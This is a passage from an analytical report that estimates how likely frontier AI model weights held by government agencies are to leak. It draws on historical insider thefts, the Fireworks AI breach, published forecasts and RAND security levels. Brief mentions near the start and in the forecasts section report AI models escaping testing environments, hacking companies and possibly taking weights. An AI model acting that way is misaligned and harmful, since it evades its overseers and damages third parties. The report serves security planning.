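AI agents working inside government systems are another possible kind of insider. There is no past record from which to estimate how often they would leak files, although *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

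### Combining several classes

No single class of past cases is right, so a practical approach is to use several, explain the weight given to each, and report how much their estimates differ.

Suppose we want the chance of insider theft, and give each class one point for each of three features: the thieves took digital files in bulk, the thefts happened since 2010, and a rival state was actively after that kind of material. Insider losses of hacking tools get three points. Thefts by administrators get two, because that class covers large stores of any kind. Wartime Los Alamos gets one. The weights are then a half, a third and a sixth, and

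average chance = 1/2 × 4.3% + 1/3 × 0.04% + 1/6 × 1.5% = 2.4%

The points are crude, but the average depends less on their exact values than on which classes are on the list. Weighting the classes equally gives an average of 1.9%. Dropping the hacking tools and keeping the other points gives about 0.5%.

A geometric average, which multiplies the figures instead of adding them, gives 0.8%. Forecasters often use it because it reduces the influence of one very high figure. But if each class's weight is the probability that its rate is the right one for this copy, the ordinary average is correct. A 50% chance that the risk is 4.3% makes the overall risk more than 2%, however low the other figures are.

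Averaging classes is appropriate only when they measure the same thing. Break-ins from outside are a separate route, so their risk adds to the risk from insiders. The classes also aren't independent evidence, because Schulte's theft is in two of the three. Anyone who reports the 2.4% should also report that the classes behind it range from 0.04% to 4.3%.

### Secrets that held, and against whom

Most of these rates depend on stores that people have heard of, and secrets that held are less likely to be among them.

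Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German codes in the Second World War, is a famous example of a well-kept secret. Nearly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations by early 1945. Any of them could have revealed the secret in one sentence, yet Germany kept using its Enigma cipher machines until the end of the war. The British public learned of the codebreaking only in the 1970s.

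But the secret leaked to the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, passed decrypted German messages to Soviet intelligence. He confessed to British investigators in 1964, and the public learned in 1979 that he had been a spy.

I treat the codebreaking as one store from 1940 to 1945. If only discovery by Germany counts as a loss, there were no losses in five store-years, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of 0.1 a year. Counting Cairncross's leak to the Soviet Union raises the estimate to 0.3. The second count is the relevant one for model weights, because a leak to any unauthorised party matters. Security staff who concentrate on the main rival can also miss a theft on behalf of a friendlier country. The Soviet Union was Britain's ally at the time, and in 2025 Nathan Laatsch of the Defense Intelligence Agency offered secrets to a friendly government.

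Bletchley Park is famous too, so adding it to the comparison doesn't fix the selection problem. A fairer sample would start from secrets chosen without regard to whether they leaked, such as every programme that a government declassified in one year. If 40 programmes had each run for five years and five had leaked (invented figures), the rate would be 5.5/200, or about 0.03 a year per programme. Even then, a historian would need the other side's archives to find every spy like Cairncross, and the programmes would be decades old by the time anyone could count them.

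### The record of weights themselves

The most direct evidence is what has happened to model weights so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It also warned that security at some developers may not be enough to stop sophisticated attackers.

Weights have leaked through people who received them legitimately. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, an early version of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer. Neither company had guarded these copies like state secrets, so the cases are weak evidence about leaks from a classified network. But both leaks came from an additional holder of the weights, and a government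 with a copy would also be one.

A more recent incident involved Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said on 9 November that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. ("Secrets" here means digital keys and passwords.)

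Other reports differ about which breach exposed what. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, says the later breach, on 24 October, exposed the datasets and "other AI-related data". In that breach, the intruders reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider. A Chinese trade report, 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says the exposed data included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. It adds that, as of its first notice on 9 October, Fireworks had found no sign that anyone had reached model data.

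Fireworks therefore lost control of some weights, but they were from customers' unfinished models, not a frontier developer's finished one. Some may have been adapted from open-weight models, which Fireworks ran for customers such as Notion. It is also unclear whether the intruders kept usable copies. The incident shouldn't be counted as a frontier theft, but it shows that thieves can reach weights through a supplier, perhaps without looking for them. According to 杨, this group wanted to resell access to models.

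Some people believe that states have already stolen frontier weights. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to American laboratories' secrets, including weights. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of the laboratories' research and code. Both are opinions about what a capable intelligence service would do, not documented thefts.

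The lack of a confirmed theft does little to rule out a high theft rate. Suppose five developers each held frontier weights for the three years from 2023 to 2025. Fifteen holder-years without a theft would give a 95% upper bound of 0.2 thefts per developer per year, or an 18% annual chance of theft for each developer. This assumes any theft would have become public. If thefts take five years to discover on average, only about a quarter of those in that period would have been discovered by the end of 2025, and the bound rises to 0.8 a year, or a 55% chance. With the same average delay, if there had been three thefts, the chance that none would be known yet is about 42%.

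### Whether governments guard weights better than companies

Aschenbrenner, who makes the best-known case for government security, argues that only a government can protect weights from a determined foreign state. A government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres with military-grade physical security and draw on the expertise of agencies such as the NSA. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after an all-out private effort to secure the weights of a very advanced model, China could probably still steal them if it made this its top priority. The expert also thought that reducing the chance of theft to single-digit percentages would more or less require a government project.

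Companies also have reasons to underinvest in security. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) argue that developers racing each other may neglect security because it slows them down, especially if their competitors are neglecting it too. After studying seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and interviewing 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, they concluded that legally binding standards would provide the most security, at the highest cost to industry. Even without new rules, they think the government could help by setting standards, sharing intelligence, testing companies' defences with simulated attacks and vetting their staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' classified intelligence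 about threats.

The agencies' own record is a reason to doubt this. Schulte, Martin, Pho and Snowden had all passed government vetting, and the threat of prison didn't stop them. The CIA network that Schulte stole from had passed its security certification. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record isn't perfect, and his examples of what foreign hackers can do include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

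Agencies tighten their rules after a loss, but the new rules can take years to work. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's leak, told AI Frontiers about extensive monitoring for unusual behaviour by insiders. The agency also began to require two people to approve high-risk tasks. Yet Pho kept taking files home until 2015, and Martin until 2016.

The record isn't enough to settle which side is right. The five American agencies had four known losses of hacking tools in 80 holder-years, while the five developers in the earlier example had no known theft in 15 holder-years. Even at the agencies' rate, the developers would have had a 43% chance of no theft in that time. The agencies have also been targets for much longer, and some of the tools they lost were published, which makes those losses easier to count.

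A classified copy has one clear advantage, which is that a laboratory can run it entirely on an isolated network. Sella Nevo, lead author on an earlier RAND report about securing weights, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. A company with paying customers has to accept that risk.

Even so, better security at an agency is mainly a reason for the agency to help protect the developer's copy. RAND's proposals and Arnold's call for government-audited data centres both take this approach. A government copy adds to the risk from the developer's copy instead of replacing it. If the developer had a 10% chance of a leak each year and the agency a 3% chance (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one leak would be 12.7%. If the agency took no copy and used its expertise to halve the developer's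 risk, the chance would be 5%.

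## A worked estimate for one copy and for several

The copy in this estimate is hypothetical but resembles the one at Los Alamos. A contractor runs a frontier model on a supercomputer at a weapons laboratory, on a classified network with no internet connection. The weights file is one to two terabytes, and about 50 people could copy it.

The estimate starts from three leak rates. The low rate comes from thefts by administrators with security clearances, the middle rate from American agencies' losses of hacking tools, and the high rate from wartime Los Alamos, which a rival state had made a top target.

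### Three rates and their adjustments

Each rate needs adjusting for the number of people with access, undetected thefts and differences in security. The table labels each step as data or judgement.

| Step | Low: administrators | Middle: hacking tools | High: wartime Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known losses (data) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Exposure (partly judgement) | 340,000 person-years | 80 holder-years | 3 store-years |
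| Starting rate per year | 0.0000074 per person | 0.056 per agency | 1.5 |
| Headcount (judgement) | × 50 | × 0.5 | × 0.1 |
| Unnoticed thefts (mostly judgement) | × 3 | × 1.8 | × 1.4 |
| Security (judgement) | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.67 |
| Break-ins from outside (mostly judgement) | + 0.0014 | already included | + 0.056 |
| Adjusted rate per year | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The low rate is based on two thefts, by Snowden and Schulte, among an invented total of 20,000 administrators. Both thefts became known because the stolen material was published, so the estimate triples the rate to allow for thefts whose material never was. It then halves the rate because an agency can encrypt stored weights and never has to give users the file. For break-ins, it adds a tenth of the rate for all the US military's classified networks combined, because the copy is on only one network.

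For the middle rate, the headcount adjustment compares 50 people with the roughly 180 who used the CIA's network, assuming that risk grows with the square root of headcount. The allowance for unnoticed thefts raises the four known losses to 7.7, assuming that quiet losses take five years to discover on average and that half never come to light. The security factor is 1 because there are reasons to raise it and to lower it. Agencies have tightened their controls since 2016, and part of a weight file is useless to a thief, but attackers now have AI models that find software flaws quickly.

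The high rate is based on four spies in three years at a laboratory of perhaps 5,000 people. If risk were proportional to headcount, a group of 50 would have a hundredth of that rate. The estimate uses a tenth, again the square root, because a rival that badly wanted the file would concentrate on the people who could reach it. It assumes six spies instead of the four now known, then takes off a third because vetting is stricter today and the rival is no longer a wartime ally. It also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every entry to the military's classified networks would end in the theft of the file.

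### How long a copy is worth stealing

The holding period is how long the laboratory keeps the copy or how long the copy is worth stealing, whichever is shorter. Supercomputers at Los Alamos last three to five years, so the laboratory could easily still have a copy after it is no longer worth stealing.

There is little reason to steal a model once anyone can download an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to five months on a set of narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

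Public tests may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of eight to ten months on those with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones. Aspen Digital reports that British and American testers found Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. An intelligence service may care most about the abilities in which open models are furthest behind.

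Rivals can also gain some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning by American agencies that six companies based in China had distilled leading American models on a large scale. Falling training costs shorten the period further, because at some point building an equivalent model becomes easier than stealing one.

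For a single model, six months is therefore a reasonable holding period and a year is a cautious one. The o3 model reached Venado in May 2025, so an open-weight model has probably matched it by now. But an agency that keeps replacing its copy with the newest model always has a model worth stealing, and one that trains its copy further on classified data may have a model that no open model will match. The two-year and five-year estimates are for cases like these.

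Secret software flaws have kept their value for much longer. The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) analysed more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Each used a flaw that had no public fix when the group found it. The study treated an exploit as dead once someone had publicly disclosed its flaw. Exploits are like weights in that both lose value when other people independently find or build the same thing. This similarity is not evidence of how often either gets stolen.

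Many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended, so averaging only the exposed ones would have underestimated how long flaws stay secret. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which counts a flaw that is still secret as having lasted at least that long. For the 127 exploits they could analyse this way, they estimated that a quarter were exposed within 1.5 years, half within 5.1 years and three quarters within 9.5 years. A model with a constant risk of exposure fitted reasonably well and gave an average of 6.9 years before exposure. It predicts 2.0, 4.8 and 9.6 years for the same three points, so it is least accurate for the early exposures.

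The 6.9-year average life is disputed. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, a man from Exodus, which supplies such exploits, says the average he has seen is closer to one year and the maximum is three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and possibly unusual, and that it shows how often flaws become public, not how often foreign agencies find them without disclosing them. The study's own measures also differ, since a 6.9-year average life implies that about 13% of flaws die in their first year, but outsiders disclosed fewer than 6% of the stockpile in a typical one-year window.

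If a model also loses its value at a random time, after L years on average, and the leak rate is r a year, then

chance of a leak while the copy is worth stealing = r × L / (1 + r × L)

At the middle rate of 0.05 a year, a copy kept for an average of six months has a 2.4% chance of leaking. If copies lasted an average of 6.9 years, as software flaws do, the chance would be 26%. For a copy kept for exactly six months, the chance is 2.5%, almost the same as with a six-month average, so the rest of the estimate uses fixed periods.

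### One holder and four

The table gives the chance of at least one leak, including leaks nobody notices. The rows for four holders assume four government copies with equal leak rates, and that each holder shares half of its risk with the others. Together, the four are then as likely to leak as two and a half independent holders. The table does not yet include the developer's own copy.

| Rate per holder per year | Holders | Six months | Two years | Five years |
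|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (low) | One | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.002 (low) | Four | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 (middle) | One | 2.5% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 0.05 (middle) | Four | 6.1% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.20 (high) | One | 9.5% | 33% | 63% |
| 0.20 (high) | Four | 22% | 63% | 92% |

If the four holders were fully independent, the two-year chance of a leak at the middle rate would be 33% instead of 22%. The figures for four holders at the high rate are probably too high, because a rival that has made the weights a top priority has a limited number of recruiters and hackers, and dividing them among four sites would lower the risk at each.

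A single estimate requires a judgement about how likely each rate is to be right. If the low rate is judged 30% likely, the middle rate 50% and the high rate 20%, the average chance of a leak from one holder is 3% over six months, 11% over two years and 24% over five. The high rate accounts for more than half of the two-year figure. Raising its probability to 40%, at the low rate's expense, increases that figure to 18%, and cutting it to 5% reduces the figure to just under 7%. Finding out whether a rival is making a serious effort to get this particular copy would therefore help improve the estimate.

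### Which input matters most

The table gives a sensitivity analysis for one holder over two years. It starts from the middle estimate of 9.5% and changes one input at a time, keeping the others fixed.

| Input | Range tried | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the leak rate | Administrators to wartime Los Alamos | 0.4% to 33% |
| Unnoticed thefts | None, to nine in ten quiet losses never discovered | 5% to 31% |
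| Holding period, instead of two years | Six months to five years | 2.5% to 22% |
| Effect of headcount | Proportional to none at all | 5% to 18% |
| Security compared with past stores | Twice as good to half as good | 5% to 18% |
| Agencies that keep hacking tools | Ten to three | 5% to 15% |

The estimate depends most on the source used for the leak rate. The assumption about unnoticed thefts has the next largest effect, though the record of spies makes the top of the range for such thefts hard to believe.

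Having only four known losses has little effect on the estimate. Carrying the statistical uncertainty in the middle rate through to the result with the Jeffreys method changes the 9.5% by only about 0.1 percentage points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the judgements, and a confidence interval computed from the four losses would not capture that uncertainty.

The holding period has the widest range of the inputs an agency controls. If a model would stay valuable for two years, deleting it and its backups after six months lowers the chance of a leak from 9.5% to 2.5%.

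### What the government's copy adds

These figures leave out the developer's own copy. An agency deciding whether to take a copy needs to know how much it would add to the total risk. If the two holders are independent,

added risk = exp(−developer's rate × t) × (1 − exp(−government's rate × t))

The government's copy raises the total chance of a leak by the chance that it leaks and the developer's copy does not. If the developer's copy would have leaked anyway, a government leak adds nothing to the total.

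Suppose the developer's copy leaks at a rate of 0.10 a year, which is an invented figure, and the government's copy leaks at the middle rate of 0.05. Over two years, the chance of a leak is 18.1% with the developer's copy alone and 25.9% with both, so the government's copy adds about 8 percentage points. It would add 0.3 points at the low rate and 27 at the high rate. Four government copies at the middle rate, with half of each copy's risk shared among them, would add 18 points.

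An official could truthfully say that the government's decision adds 8 points of risk, that the government's copy has a 9.5% chance of leaking, or that there is a 26% chance of at least one copy leaking. The 26% figure is the right one for planning a response to a leak, but attributing all of it to the government's copy would be misleading. If the two holders share weaknesses, the added risk is below 8 points.

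### Published forecasts of weight theft

Most published forecasts are about model weights held by companies. In *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI projects, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. The scenario doesn't give a probability for this theft, but Dean also published the results of polls at security workshops.

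In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. That 78% is the share of respondents who agreed, not the probability of theft. If "most likely" means more than 50%, each of the 21 expected a rate of at least 0.14 thefts a year across all American companies combined.

The median forecast for *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* on the forecasting site Metaculus was 65% in December 2024, based on only six people's answers. The question covers any theft or leak before 2030. On Manifold, a play-money market, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* stood at 41% in May 2026. It covers announcements by Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic before 2027.

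The table converts these chances to yearly rates. It divides the first two among an assumed five developers, and Manifold's among the four developers Manifold names.

| Forecast | Chance | Rate per year, all developers | Rate per year, each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's poll, before 2030 | At least 50% | At least 0.14 | At least 0.03 |
| Metaculus, before 2030 | 65% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Manifold, before 2027 | 41% | 0.90 | 0.23 |

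The first two are close to the middle rate of 0.05, which is mildly reassuring, though a company's weights are on machines connected to the internet, so its risk could differ greatly from a laboratory's. Manifold's rate looks too high. The market counts only thefts by cyberattack that the developer discovers and announces. The theft could have happened at any time since the market opened, but the announcement had to come within the remaining seven months or so. An automated trader on the site put the chance at 18%, which would be 0.09 a year for each developer. With less than a month of 2026 left, no theft has been confirmed.

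There is little evidence on how accurate such forecasters are. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022) was about Meta's OPT model. The median forecast from 57 people was 1%, and the model did not leak that year. But Meta's next well-known model, LLaMA, leaked in March 2023.

Forecasters have also considered theft by AI models themselves. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI's systems had escaped a testing environment in July and hacked another AI company. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, 14 forecasters together gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the systems took OpenAI weights. The chance that the systems took them, confirmed or not, may be higher.

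Respondents to Dean's polls also gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after efforts to keep such people out. If every researcher is equally likely to be one, the chance for a group of 50 is 16%. The high rate used here gives about 25% over two years from spies alone. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Dean's assumptions about compromised staff also draw on the Manhattan Project.

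Ten participants thought that if weights were stolen in 2027, there was a 47% chance that the US government would discover the theft within a month. If discovery took five years on average, as it has for American spies, the chance would be under 2%. The participants may have been thinking of better monitoring or of intelligence from inside the rival's programme. If they are right, the middle rate includes too large an allowance for unnoticed thefts.

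RAND's report on securing model weights defines five security levels. The strictest, SL5, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion each. In an online discussion, one commenter took SL5 to mean an 80 to 90% chance that such an operation would fail over two years, which implies a 5 to 11% chance of theft each year. Another, who said he had worked in formal security, replied that no measures could achieve even 80% for a file in use.

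Dean defines the same level as a 95% chance of resisting an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If a rival kept trying, with a new 5% chance of success every two months, it would have a 26% chance of succeeding within a year and 46% within two. The risk at this level therefore depends heavily on how long the attack lasts.

All these figures assume a top-priority effort. If the chance of such an effort during the two years were 30%, the commenter's figures would imply an overall chance of theft from that source of only 3 to 6%. The high rate of 0.20 used here is above the commenter's range, which makes sense for a copy that may not meet the strictest standard.

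### Whether the numbers are too precise

One can reasonably object that these figures are more precise than the evidence supports. Most inputs to the middle estimate of 9.5% are guesses, and multiplying guesses doesn't make them more reliable. The estimate could also mislead officials who see only the final number, and others could cite whichever row suits them. A range of 0.4% to 33% over two years is therefore a better summary, though it is not a confidence interval and the true chance could be outside it.

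However, leaving out the numbers would not remove the guesses. An official who calls the risk "low" might mean 0.4% or 9.5%, and nobody could show which assumption was wrong. If the assumptions are stated, readers can calculate how a new fact changes the estimate. For example, if ten agencies had kept hacking tools since 2011 with no further losses, the exposure would double to 160 holder-years, which would halve the middle rate and lower the two-year chance to 4.9%.

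Numbers also make it easier to notice when someone relaxes a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) makes this argument for stating the maximum risk a developer will accept as a probability and a severity. All twelve AI companies whose safety policies it assessed scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An agency could set its limit before it takes a copy. If it accepted a 5% total chance of a leak, then at the middle rate it could keep a copy of a model that stayed valuable for about a year, but not one that stayed valuable for two.
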